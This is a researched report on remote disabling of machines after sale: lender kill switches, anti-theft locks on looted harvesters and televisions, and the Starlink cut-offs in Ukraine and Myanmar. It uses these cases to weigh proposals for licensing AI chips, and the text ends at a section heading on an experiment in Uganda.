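# Remote disabling of machines by their sellers after sale, and what it implies for AI chips

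## What does it mean to disable a machine after it has been sold?

Remote disabling means stopping a machine, or removing one of its functions, from a distance after the buyer has taken delivery. It became practical as manufacturers put radios and updatable software into ordinary goods, and is now possible in cars, buses, phones and home solar systems. Lenders use it on cars whose buyers have fallen behind on their loans. Sellers have tried it against thieves, including on farm machines that looters took from Melitopol, Ukraine, in 2022. Tesla has removed features from cars that people already owned. More recently, researchers have proposed building the same capability into the chips that train AI systems, so that a smuggled chip would stop working.

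Disabling a machine after sale is often called "bricking". The word usually means making a device permanently inoperable, but *Regulation through "bricking"* (Tusikov, 2019) uses it for any software impairment that a manufacturer deliberately pushes to a product. Remote disabling is broader than either sense because it also includes temporary locks set by someone other than the manufacturer, such as a lender who locks a machine and unlocks it the same day.

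The definition excludes locks that a company fits before sale. Keurig coffee makers, one of Tusikov's examples, reject other companies' pods, but they already have that limit when they are sold. The definition also excludes switches that only the owner controls, because they give the seller no power over the buyer. For example, Google lets people remotely ring, lock or erase their own lost Android phones, and Android Authority's *Google's offline device lock feature only works twice a day (APK teardown)* (2024) covers a related anti-theft lock that works even without a connection. Hughes (2026) explains in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* that the impaired-driving technology discussed for US cars from 2027 would act inside the car and that the government will not be able to turn cars off remotely, so this technology is not a remote switch either.

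### The five parts of a disabling system

Every system for remotely disabling machines needs a record of which machines to stop, a person or rule that decides, a channel that carries the decision, a component that acts on it, and a way to restore normal operation. Each part can fail even when the other four work.

The record is usually a payment ledger or a list of stolen machines, and it is only as accurate as what people enter in it. John Deere's service contract (2018) for customers in the European Union, Ukraine, Russia and a few other countries requires them to tell the company immediately if any on-board communications equipment goes missing. Until somebody reports the theft, a stolen tractor may look like any other tractor at work. Payment ledgers also lag. Mind the Product's *Designing enforcement as user experience* describes a phone-lending business in which many payments took minutes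 or hours to register, so a phone could lock on a customer who had already paid.

Someone then has to act on the record. US car lenders often do this themselves. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, points out that a creditor can disable a car with a button or a phone app, whereas repossession typically requires sending an agent to take it. It says creditors may therefore disable cars sooner and more often than they would repossess them. Disabling can also follow a fixed rule. Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile carrier, begins locking a financed phone on the fourth day after a missed payment, according to 9to5Google.

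The manufacturer, a dealer, a lender or the state may control the switch, and they often share control. On recent Android phones, the locking component is part of the operating system, but the company that financed the phone gives the order to lock it, according to Bayton, a reference site on Android system apps. States have mostly worked through companies. In 2006, after a patent suit by the digital video recorder maker TiVo, a Texas court ordered the satellite broadcaster EchoStar to disable recorders its customers already had. For AI chips, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would give the decision to a regulator. He thinks chipmakers should probably not make it because they have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer brings bad publicity, but they could still deliver the regulator's permits from their own servers.

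Most modern vehicles can receive remote commands through a telematics unit, an on-board computer and radio that also report the machine's position and condition. Under Deere's contract, the service can, depending on the subscription, show the machine's display on a screen elsewhere and let a dealer read diagnostic data, service the machine remotely and update the software in its components. The contract has no clause on stopping the machine, but the power to update software may be enough to do so. Machines depend on firmware, the low-level software that runs their hardware. A company that can change firmware by radio or internet, which engineers call an over-the-air update, can in principle install a version that does not run.

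In 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, tested its electric buses for vulnerability to remote disabling. It drove new buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and three-year-old ones from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside underground mines to block outside signals, Fortune (2025) reported. The VDL buses could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong buses could. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that Yutong had access to the control system for battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, and so could "in theory" stop a bus. Because such access may be enough, a buyer cannot rule out remote disabling just because nobody designed a way to stop the buses remotely.

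How a machine stops depends on which component carries out the command. The simplest case is the starter-interrupt device, a unit wired into a car's starting circuit. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) describes how lenders use it to disable the ignition remotely and, if the unit has GPS, to find the car. An engine needs its starter only to start, so breaking that circuit does not stop a car already on the road, though a command to the engine controller could. Changing a feature setting, a software value that turns a particular function on or off, leaves the rest of the machine working as before. In a computer chip, the natural place for a disabling control is the boot process, the sequence of checks that runs when the chip powers up.

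These choices also determine whether the disabling is total or partial. Android's lock for financed phones leaves a few functions working, including emergency calls. Tesla's removals took away features but left the cars drivable. For AI chips, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either, so a chip whose permit has run out would shut down or continue at reduced capacity. Removing a single function can also make the whole machine unusable. In 2016, after Galaxy Note 7 phones had caught fire and customers had returned more than 90 percent of the affected ones, Samsung sent the remaining US phones an update that blocked charging, which would leave a phone without power by the next day. The same update also ended the phones' use as mobile devices.

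Samsung had no reason to make the disabling reversible, but lenders do, because a borrower facing a permanent lock would have no reason to pay. A car with a starter-interrupt device will start again once the borrower makes up the missed payment, and some US states also require an emergency code that the lender can send to a stranded borrower, as Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) reported.

### Three designs, and what each does when contact is lost

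Engineers say a lock "fails open" if the machine keeps working when it loses contact with the controlling system, and "fails closed" if the machine stops. Most practical differences between disabling systems follow from the choice between the two.

A command lock stops a machine when the seller sends it a message, so it fails open, meaning that a machine that receives no message keeps running. Moja Norwegia reported from Ruter's tests that taking the SIM card out of the Yutong buses cuts the connection and leaves the operator with full local control. That is reassuring for a bus company, but a thief would do the same to keep the seller from disabling a stolen machine.

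A machine with an expiring authorisation stops working unless a new authorisation arrives. Early starter-interrupt devices, which lenders used on borrowers' cars, worked this way. *Remote Control* (Rubenstrunk, Gold and Velaz Rivero, 2024) reprints an article in which the law professor Juliet Moringiello describes one such device, the PayTeck. It required a new code every thirty days, which the lender gave the borrower after each monthly payment, and the car would not start without the right code. Later devices disable the car by remote command instead, so the car keeps working if no command arrives.

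Customers of home solar companies in Africa and Asia pay a deposit of $10 to $50 on a system worth $60 to $200, then buy days of electricity in advance (Waldron, Manley and colleagues, 2018, *Taming the Strange Beasts*). The system shuts off when the days run out and unlocks permanently once the customer has bought the agreed total, which is 6 to 60 months' worth. The shutoff appeals to lenders because, as CGAP's *Remote Lockouts* notes, sending someone to repossess a small solar unit in a remote area is expensive, if it is possible at all.

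None of this requires a network connection to the machine. EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens*, the documentation for a freely available version, sets out the steps:

1. The seller's server and the device share a secret key and a nine-digit starting code.
2. After a payment the server generates a new nine-digit code, and the customer types it into a keypad on the device.
3. The last three digits carry the number of days. The server adds that number to the last three digits of the starting code, so with a starting code of 123456789 a purchase of 50 days gives 789 + 50 = 839. The device subtracts 789 and gets 50 back. (If the sum passes 999, the server subtracts 1,000.)
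4. To check that the code is genuine, the device runs a scrambling function that depends on the secret key over and over, and accepts the code only if it matches one of the next 30 results in the series.

A used code therefore adds nothing the second time. The limit of 30 makes guessing harder, though a customer who loses 30 codes in a row will find the next one invalid. Other codes reset the number of days, switch the lock off for good, or switch it back on with zero days left. A customer has little reason to type in that last kind, so without a network the seller can disable the machine mainly by not issuing the next code.

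Petrie's proposal for AI chips, offline licensing, has the same structure. When the chip boots, it checks for an unused permit with the regulator's digital signature, and it does not compute without one. Each permit covers a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. An owner whose chips have no network connection could request new permits by email.

In these systems, the length of each permission determines how long a seller may have to wait to stop a machine and how long an honest owner who loses contact has to reconnect. With thirty-day codes, either period can be up to thirty days. One-day codes would stop thieves sooner, but they would also stop every customer whose connection failed over a weekend.

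Service withdrawal is the third design, in which the seller ends an outside service that the machine needs. Often nobody designed this dependence as a way to disable the machine. In 2014 Nest, a sister company of Google, bought the Revolv hub, a box that linked a home's lights, garage door openers, motion sensors and thermostats. In 2016 Nest announced that it would end the Revolv service on 16 May, and the hubs, which relied on that service, stopped working. Deere's contract also allows the company to interrupt its service for late payment or for use on a stolen device, but this is mainly a data service, and a tractor can plough without it. Whether a machine keeps working after a withdrawal (fails open) or stops (fails closed) depends on how much of its operation the manufacturer has put on computers the owner does not control.

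### One pump under each design

In a hypothetical case, a farmer buys a diesel irrigation pump with a telematics unit on a three-year loan. She pays on time every month. In the first year a falling branch breaks the antenna, and she has it repaired. In the second year the seller goes bankrupt.

Under a command lock, she may not notice either event. The broken antenna cannot receive a stop message, but nobody was going to send one. After the bankruptcy the pump keeps running, though the power to stop it still exists and could pass to whoever buys the seller's systems. However, a command lock fails open only if it was open when contact ended. If the seller had locked her pump by mistake the day before the branch fell, the message releasing it could not have arrived, and the pump would have stayed off.

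Suppose instead that the pump needs a new permission by radio every thirty days, and that the antenna breaks on day 12. The pump runs for another 18 days and then stops, perhaps in the middle of the growing season, even though her payments are up to date. If the pump had a keypad, the seller could read her a code over the telephone. But if the seller has closed, even a pump with a keypad will stop when its last permission runs out, unless another company has taken over issuing permissions or the seller sent out permanent unlock codes before it closed.

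Solar lenders had not prepared well for a company's failure. Waldron and colleagues asked 12 leading pay-as-you-go companies and investors who would look after the customers. Three had plans for creditors to keep the systems running with a skeleton staff, one counted on a spare team from its parent group, and another had once taken over a competitor's customers. The rest had no concrete plan. A rescue can work. When the Norwegian firm Brighterlite got into difficulties, EcoEnergy bought its 3,000 customers in Pakistan for $100,000, and two-thirds of those with working systems stayed active, even though the two companies' software was incompatible. Bhavani Shanker of Singapore Management University has pointed out in a university summary that poor families lose their electricity when no rescuer appears.

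Suppose instead that the pump has no lock but gets its watering schedule from the seller's server. If the antenna breaks, the farmer gets no new schedules until she replaces it, but she can still start the pump by hand. If the seller goes bankrupt and the server shuts down, she can still start it by hand, but she loses new schedules permanently. If the start command also came from the server, the pump would not start in either case.

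The Fisker Ocean, an electric car, falls somewhere between those two pumps. When Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, it left about 11,000 owners without software updates or a warranty. Accounts differ on how badly this affected the cars. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* describes brakes, airbags and door locks that needed periodic contact with Fisker's servers, and cars that lost "critical functionality". The Drive's *Fisker Buyer Will Pay for Critical EV Service Data, Saving Bankruptcy Deal* reports that the cars could still be driven but would lose updates, remote access and diagnostics. The second account fits better with what followed, because owners kept their cars on the road through an association of 4,000 members that bought parts in bulk and worked on the software.

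Connected services for privately owned Fisker cars depended on American Lease, which bought Fisker's remaining cars and agreed to pay a further $2.5 million for access to the software and servers. American Lease had a handshake deal with the owners' association to keep private cars connected, but then asked the association to cover 58 percent of the running costs. The association asked for itemised invoices, American Lease refused, and the owners lost their remote connection over the dispute.

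## Does remote disabling keep looted and stolen machines from being used?

Most people have less sympathy for a thief than for the Fisker owners, who had paid for their cars, so remote disabling is easiest to defend in cases of theft, provided it works. A remote lock could stop the thief from using the machine, reduce what a buyer will pay for it, or, if thieves know about the lock in advance, may deter them from stealing the machine at all. A lock can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a thief may still be able to sell the engine and gearbox from a harvester that won't start, and a lock that works perfectly won't deter thieves who don't know about it.

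### The Melitopol harvesters

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in south-east Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there. CNN published the main account of the theft, Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, on 1 May 2022.

The soldiers began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. The combines were worth $300,000 each. Rival groups of troops seem to have been involved, some coming in the morning and others in the evening. A camera recorded one of their flatbed trucks with a white "Z", the symbol of the invasion, on its side. Some machines went only as far as a nearby village, but others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia. GPS tracked them as far as the village of Zakhan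 Yurt.

The looters could not start the harvesters in Chechnya. CNN's contact in Melitopol said that "the harvesters were locked remotely". When CNN published its report, the machines appeared to be idle at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact believed that the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and said that the looters would make some money even if they sold the harvesters for spare parts.

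Almost all of this comes from one person, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The contact was in Melitopol, and the harvesters were in Chechnya. GPS data would show where a harvester was, but the contact would have needed another source to know what happened when someone tried to start it. CNN also did not report who sent the lock command.

Later articles disagree about who disabled the machines. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* and Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* credited the manufacturer. All three relied on CNN, so they add no evidence about who did it. The Drive (2022) noticed that none of the reports identified who sent the command, and it asked Deere for details but got no answer before publication. Reichenberger (2022),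 in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, asked the major manufacturers about the stolen machines and had no reply by press time. Deere does not seem to have commented since. Its statement on the war covers its employees, its dealers and its withdrawal from the Russian market.

Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) included a video that circulated with the story, showing Deere tractors and Claas combines leaving on lorries under police escort. According to the Ukrainian caption, the thieves had taken those machines from the Donetsk region, whereas Melitopol is in the Zaporizhzhia region. The video makes organised looting more believable, but it is not evidence either way about whether anyone locked the machines.

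The best corroboration came from Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer. The German broadcaster DW reported that Agrotek-Invest, a Ukrainian farm machinery dealer, had written several Facebook posts about the theft of Deere harvesters and Väderstad machines. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines had a remote lock and would not work. The company said this publicly under its own name, and the claim apparently did not depend on CNN's contact. But Väderstad is known for seed drills and cultivators, which a tractor pulls, so its lock presumably acted on electronic controls and may have had nothing to do with the Deere harvesters. A manufacturer also has a reason to announce a lock whether or not it works, because the announcement deters people from buying stolen machines.

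The evidence makes it likely that somebody locked several of the machines and that the harvesters were useless to the looters for at least a short time, but it does not show that the lock disabled all 27. CNN's opening lines describe the thieves as unable to use any of the equipment, but the contact's quoted words are about harvesters, and CNN did not report on the condition of the machines that stayed near Melitopol. No one appears to have published what happened to the machines later. If the consultants succeeded in June, the lock delayed the looters by a few weeks. If they failed, the looters may have lost most of the machines' value, less whatever the parts sold for.

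The looting went on for weeks, and the soldiers apparently learned about the lock only after they had hauled the harvesters to Chechnya, so the lock could not have deterred them from stealing.

### Could Deere's network have carried the lock?

Deere's ability to update software remotely might have been enough to stop a harvester, but only if the machine was connected to the company's network, JDLink. A dealer connects a machine by activating its telematics unit, usually with a code from John Deere. An unsold harvester in a dealer's yard might never have been activated, though the tracking to Zakhan Yurt suggests that some of Agrotek's machines had been. Taking the machines to Russia would not necessarily have broken the connection, since Deere's service contract covers Russia as well as Ukraine.

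John Deere tells customers that dealers can push updates over the same connection, so either Agrotek or Deere could have sent a lock, and both of the competing attributions are plausible. Deere's documents do not describe how the lock would have worked inside the machine. It would have required either a lock already present in the harvester's software or an update that kept the engine from starting. DW mentions that the stolen machines had geofencing, a virtual boundary on a map. Under Deere's contract, a machine that crosses its geofence triggers a text message to the customer, which would explain how people followed the harvesters but not why the machines failed to start.

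Other manufacturers openly sell remote engine locks. Equipment World's *Bobcat Adds Theft-Fighting Function to Shut Down Engine Remotely* describes a feature that lets Bobcat owners start or stop their machines' engines from a web portal or phone app. Bobcat says the feature can help deter theft and speed up recovery. The owner controls it, but the engineering would be much the same if a dealer did, so what CNN described requires no unusual technology.

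Remote disabling requires good timing. A seller who wants to disable a stolen machine has to keep providing service to it until the command has gone through. Deere's contract allows it to cut off service to a stolen unit, but if Deere had done that first, no lock command could have reached the machine afterwards. Any delay also gives the thief time to disconnect the antenna.

### Samsung's looted televisions

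During riots in South Africa in July 2021, looters took televisions from Samsung's distribution centre at Cato Ridge, in KwaZulu-Natal. On 28 July Samsung (2021) announced that it had activated a blocking system that would disable all functions of the stolen sets.

The mechanism avoids the timing problem in Melitopol because the television starts the check, so Samsung did not have to find the sets or catch them while they were online. According to Stuff (2021), a South African technology magazine, when a set connects to the internet, its serial number is checked against a list of the stolen ones, and the set locks if there is a match. Most of the sets need a connection when first set up. Samsung also had an unusually good record of the stolen sets, since they came from its own warehouse and it presumably knew which serial numbers had been there.

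The lock affects whoever plugs the television in, who may not be the looter. A looter who sells a boxed set for cash is paid before the buyer tries to use it. The lock can lower the price of stolen sets only if buyers have heard of it, so publicity is at least as important as the software. Consistent with this, Samsung said the block would reduce the incentive to sell stolen sets in South Africa and abroad. Mike van Lier, the director of consumer electronics at Samsung South Africa, gave a similar explanation in SABC News' *Samsung activates remote blocking system on its TVs following looting in KZN*.

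Locking probably lowered the resale value of the stolen televisions more than that of the farm machinery from Melitopol. A household wants a working television and has little use for its parts, whereas a farm-machinery workshop can use a gearbox from a harvester. But Samsung did not say in its July announcement how many sets had been stolen or locked, and without street prices from before and after the announcement, the size of the effect is a guess.

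Samsung announced the block 17 days after the date from which it counted the thefts, too late to deter the people who had emptied the warehouse, but it might deter the next looters. In an August release reproduced in Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021), Samsung said that all its televisions had the function and that rightful owners could keep using theirs with a valid proof of purchase. Thieves in South Africa could now know in advance that a Samsung set might lock, though there also seem to be no figures on whether this changed what they took.

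### Kadyrov's Cybertruck

A 2024 claim from Chechnya resembles the Melitopol story but has weaker support. That August, Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, posted a video of himself driving a Tesla Cybertruck with what looked like a machine gun on the roof. He said Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had given him the truck, which Musk called a lie. In September Kadyrov wrote that Musk had switched the truck off remotely and that it had needed a tow, as Hogg (2024) reported in *Chechen leader accuses Elon Musk of remotely disabling his machine gun-wielding Cybertruck*. Kadyrov also said the truck had been in combat in Ukraine.

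Bloomberg's *Chechen leader Kadyrov says Musk remotely disabled Cybertruck* (2024) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, which leaves only Kadyrov's word. He had publicly praised the truck's performance, so a breakdown or battle damage would have been more awkward for him to admit than interference by Musk. A remote lock and a dead power system could also look the same to the people towing the truck. The case is therefore poor evidence that Tesla disabled even this one truck, and it provides no evidence about resale value.

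Kadyrov's case is slightly more informative about deterrence. He evidently believed, or wanted others to believe, that Musk could disable his vehicles at will, but Drive Tesla Canada's *Russian warlord adds more Cybertrucks, claims Musk remotely disabled one* reported that he had added more of them. He uses such trucks largely for show, and the risk that one might stop working was apparently not a strong reason for him to choose something else.

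### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offers much better evidence on whether disabling prevents use, because people on both sides of a war described what happened when terminals stopped working. A terminal is useless without the network, so it fails closed when SpaceX withdraws service by refusing the connection.

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals anyway. Nordsint's *A mistake in the declarations* (2026) traced imports through Russian companies and vendors, and described how subscriber accounts in third countries, often in Europe, helped users get round the blocking. Soldiers used the terminals for internet access and drone video. By the end of 2025 they were also attaching them to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front line, according to Kolomychenko's *How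 Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (2026).

Reports of Russian use appeared in 2024, but the shut-off came only in February 2026. SpaceX could refuse any terminal a connection, but it needed to know which ones to refuse. Location alone could not separate the two armies' terminals, because both sides were using identical equipment along a moving front. Sales records could not either, because many of the terminals that came through unofficial channels were presumably in Ukrainian hands. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that only half of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine by the autumn of 2025 had come through official channels.

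Ukraine and SpaceX made a list of the Starlink terminals allowed to work in Ukraine, and SpaceX shut off the rest. Ukrainian users registered their terminals through DELTA, a military platform, or Diia, a civilian government portal. Users therefore had to show that their terminals were legitimate, where previously SpaceX had to work out which ones were not. SpaceX also disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 90 kilometres per hour (70, according to a Ukrainian analyst) to prevent its use on attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* reports that some Ukrainian units lost service too.

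The shut-off worked quickly. Musk wrote on 1 February that the steps against Russian use appeared to have worked, according to TechSpot's *Russian forces thrown communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (2026), and Ukrainian brigades told Euromaidan Press that Russian terminals "became just bricks". The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the shut-off was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. Kitachayev (2026) reported in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* that Ukraine took more ground than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023.

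It is harder to say how much of that ground Ukraine gained because of the shut-off. The area itself is uncertain. The Insider's *No connection* put it at more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, Ukrainian media reported up to 300, and the mapping project DeepState classed the land as a grey zone that Ukraine had not fully liberated. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Kitachayev that the loss of Starlink was one of the factors behind the advance. On 10 February Russia's own internet censor also began slowing Telegram, the messaging app through which many Russian units sent coordinates and shared drone footage, although the authorities later agreed to postpone this in the war zone. An estimate that attributes all of February's changes to the Starlink shut-off will therefore be too high.

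The Russian army also had other ways to communicate. Command posts in the rear could use cables or fixed satellite dishes, so the loss mainly affected infantry and drone teams near the front, some of whom set up chains of Wi-Fi relays. Analysts told RFE/RL that Russia could still fly drones by radio control or autonomous guidance, though less accurately and more slowly. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency but not a collapse of command. Stupak thought Russia would take about three months, possibly longer, to deploy a technical solution on a large scale.

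By November 2026 Russia had at least a partial substitute for Starlink. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, it was already using its own Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, as Flynn (2026) reported in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*. In March an analyst still called the project uncertain because the first launches, due in December 2025, had not taken place. Russia had therefore started to replace the Starlink terminals within nine months of losing them. SpaceX can keep blocking Russia's use of its terminals indefinitely, but the military benefit to Ukraine shrinks as Russia finds substitutes.

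The effect on resale is less clear. A terminal not on Ukraine's list should have lost most of its value to a Russian unit at that front. But Kolomychenko describes automated Telegram accounts whose operators claimed they could activate terminals remotely, which suggests they expected demand for reactivating disabled ones. Russian forces also did not give up on Starlink after the shut-off. Ukraine's security service reported detaining people whom Russia had allegedly recruited to register terminals under Ukrainian names. Stupak doubted that this would work for long, since SpaceX could still see a registered terminal operating on the Russian side of the front.

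### The same restriction on Ukraine's own terminals

In October 2026 speed limits again disrupted drones over Ukraine, this time Ukrainian ones. The terminals had not been looted, but the episode provides the closest thing to a measurement of what such a restriction can do. The limits affected Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, which the company provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon.

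On the morning of 14 October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The threshold dropped to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later. But Ukrainian media reported on the 15th that service had fully resumed. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters the order came from the White House, while Axios' sources denied that the administration was involved. Musk said that the US authorities own and control the Starshield systems.

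Kuragina cites figures from Oko Gora, a project that compiles public evidence of strikes. On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average. Russian gun crews could more easily shoot down drones that had to fly slowly to stay connected, and one Ukrainian commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Limiting only the speed at which the terminals would work took away much of their value for this task but left ordinary communications in place.

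The 71 percent figure needs some caution because it compares one day with a monthly average, and strikes vary daily with weather and operations. It counts only recorded hits, and some take time to surface. It also covers the first day, when crews were most surprised. They were soon testing how fast they could fly without losing the link and changing their tactics to suit. The first-day loss is therefore probably close to the largest effect this restriction could have, and the effect of a longer one would shrink as users adjusted.

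SpaceX lifted the limits on 24 October, but by 12 November they were back along the whole front line and in the occupied territories. Ukraine then looked for alternatives to Starlink, as Russia had in the spring. Kuragina expects an independent satellite network to take years, and thinks a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones is the realistic course. *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026) describes signs that Ukraine has turned to an Israeli satellite system for strikes on Russian oil refineries.

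### Starlink in Myanmar's scam compounds

Criminals in south-east Asia, like the Russian army, have smuggled in Starlink terminals when they had no good alternative network. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, gangs run large compounds from which workers defraud people over the internet. In February 2025 Thailand cut the cross-border internet connections to five areas with such compounds. Satellite connections were already spreading there, and the cut-off helped to create demand for more Starlink terminals, which would then have to be disabled too. *Lifeline or Liability?*, by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, cites data from the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, which counted 2,492 Starlink connections in eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice the number a year before.

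In October 2025, after a raid on the compound KK Park turned up 30 sets of Starlink equipment, a SpaceX vice-president, Lauren Dreyer, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 kits near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. It was unclear when SpaceX had done so, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. The number is large enough to cover every connection in the April count, but that doesn't show that all of them were cut off, because the two figures cover different dates and areas, and a connection is not the same thing as a kit. According to some reports, SpaceX missed units in KK Park itself and in another compound, Deko Park. In November the US Department of Justice issued seizure warrants for further terminals and indicated that SpaceX should disable them.

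SpaceX could have disabled more of the gangs' terminals by shutting off whole districts, but that would have seriously harmed other users. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that 80 of Myanmar's 330 cities have no conventional internet access, and doctors, aid workers and journalists there use the same satellite service as the gangs. Ukraine's government could list the terminals it wanted to keep working, but no authority that legitimate users trusted was in a position to do this in Myanmar, so SpaceX had to pick out the suspicious ones.

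The scams continued. PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* covers the raids, the demolition of buildings at KK Park and the Starlink shut-off. It quotes Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network that helps trafficking victims. He thinks a crackdown is real only when the authorities arrest the syndicates' leaders and seize their wealth. A terminal costs little compared with a scam compound's income, so a gang that loses a hundred can treat the loss as a running cost.

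This helps to explain why deterrence is the hardest of the three effects to find. A lock deters thieves or smugglers only if it takes away more than they expect to gain, and both the gang and the Russian army had a great deal to gain from each month of connection. The Stimson Center expects scam operations to move to new places, smuggle in new terminals or switch to rival satellite services as these enter the market. Ordinary thieves have less to gain, so a lock might well matter more to them. To find out, researchers would have to compare thefts before and after a lock became widely known, for models with the lock and similar models without it. No such figures are available for the looted harvesters, televisions or terminals.

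## Do starter-interrupt devices make borrowers pay?

A lock's effect on borrowers is easier to measure than its effect on thieves, because a lender can randomly choose which loans include one. Researchers have run such an experiment, though with solar systems in Uganda rather than cars. In the United States, where car lenders have used starter-interrupt devices since at least the 1990s, most of the figures come from companies that sell the devices or dealers who use them.

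### How the device works

A starter-interrupt device works through a relay, a switch in the starting circuit that a small electric current opens or closes. When the relay is open, no current reaches the starter, so the car won't start. The Truth About Cars' *How 'Buy Here Pay Here' GPS Tracking Devices Work* (2017), by a former installer, explains that dealers can buy units that only track the car or that can also stop it from starting, and that prices generally begin below $100.

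On the older keypad models, the lender enters the borrower's payment in the manufacturer's web application to get each new code, according to Atta-Krah. One such device, PassTime, sounds for 20 seconds as the due date approaches and shows a countdown starting three days before, according to F&I and Showroom's *Dealers and Lenders Use Starter-Interrupt Devices to Reduce Risk* (2004). On the last day, the number one flashes and the device beeps.

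Some devices combine a monthly code with a remote shut-off that a lender can use when a borrower is just one day late, according to CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine*.

PassTime's manufacturer says that a borrower whose car won't start can call at any hour for an emergency code that allows another 24 hours of driving. Atta-Krah cites reports that such codes sometimes failed, or that borrowers could get only one a month.

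### How many cars have one?

The usual estimate, that about 2 million US vehicles had starter-interrupt devices, comes from a September 2014 New York Times article, which GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, and many others repeated. Earlier figures are consistent with it. PassTime's manufacturer had sold about 160,000 units by 2004, and in 2006 Ken Shilson, the founder of a dealers' association, put the total for all makers at 1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Some High-Risk Auto Buyers, Repo Man Is a High-Tech Gadget*. By 2014 PassTime alone claimed more than 1 million in use.

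There seems to be no newer count of cars with the devices. Dealers were still discussing how to use the devices at a trade convention in 2026, according to Advantage GPS's *NIADA 2026 Takeaways for BHPH Dealers*.

A much larger figure, that up to 70 percent of subprime borrowers have a kill switch, comes from one remark by a PassTime executive. Claims Journal's *FTC Conducting Probe of Auto Lenders' Kill Switches* (2017) reports her estimate that between 35 and 70 percent of cars with subprime loans may have "one of these gadgets", which included GPS trackers that can't stop a car. Auto Finance News then repeated the range as if it applied to kill switches alone. The difference is large, because cars financed by a lender such as DriveTime, which told Bloomberg that it usually installed GPS but never kill switches, could count towards her estimate but not towards a figure for kill switches.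 Even for both kinds of device together, her estimate is a guess, because the range is so wide and PassTime sells the devices.

### PassTime's figure for late payments

PassTime's best-known claim is that its devices cut late payments from 29 percent to 7 percent. Van Allen (2014), in *Car Lenders Turn to Remote Disabling Devices for Missed Payments*, attributed it to the company. But F&I and Showroom had printed the same numbers ten years earlier and credited them to Leedom & Associates, a consultancy for car dealers. The claim that spread in 2014 described the keypad model.

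Neither article mentions a control group, so the drop from 29 to 7 could have other causes. A dealer who installs the devices may also start checking incomes more carefully or calling late customers sooner. Buyers who expect to miss payments may go to another dealer, which improves the first dealer's figures without making anyone more likely to pay. And if a dealer adopts the devices after an unusually bad year, the figures would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

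The company later made bolder claims in its reply to the New York Times, which Auto Remarketing's *PassTime Refutes Shut-Off Allegations Made in New York Times Story* reproduces at length. The company said default rates fell from "as high as 40 percent" to below 5 percent and repossession rates fell from 25 or 30 percent to below 3 percent. It attributed these figures to independent studies that it did not name. The phrase "as high as" also suggests that the 40 percent figure comes from the worst dealers.

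"Buy here, pay here" dealers lend their customers the money for the cars they sell. Shilson's association, the National Alliance of Buy Here, Pay Here Dealers, has collected larger samples. F&I and Showroom's *NABD Payment Assurance Study Released* (2009) describes a study of 83,000 loans on cars with starter interrupts or GPS. F&I and Showroom's *NABD Releases Payment Assurance White Paper* (2011) describes a survey of more than 100 dealers with about 150,000 units between them. But a survey of users, however large, leaves out dealers who tried the devices and stopped using them.

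National figures don't show an improvement of the size PassTime claims. According to S&P Global Ratings, 2.95 percent of subprime car loans were at least 60 days past due in 2010, and about 5 percent were in December 2016. Bloomberg's *Auto Loan Delinquencies Hit Record for Riskiest Borrowers* (2025) reports that Fitch Ratings put the share of subprime borrowers that far behind at 6.65 percent in October 2025, the highest since Fitch's data began in 1994. The two agencies may count differently, and late payments might have risen even more without the devices. Still, a record national rate seems unlikely if most subprime cars had a device that cut late payments by three-quarters.

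### The experiment in Uganda

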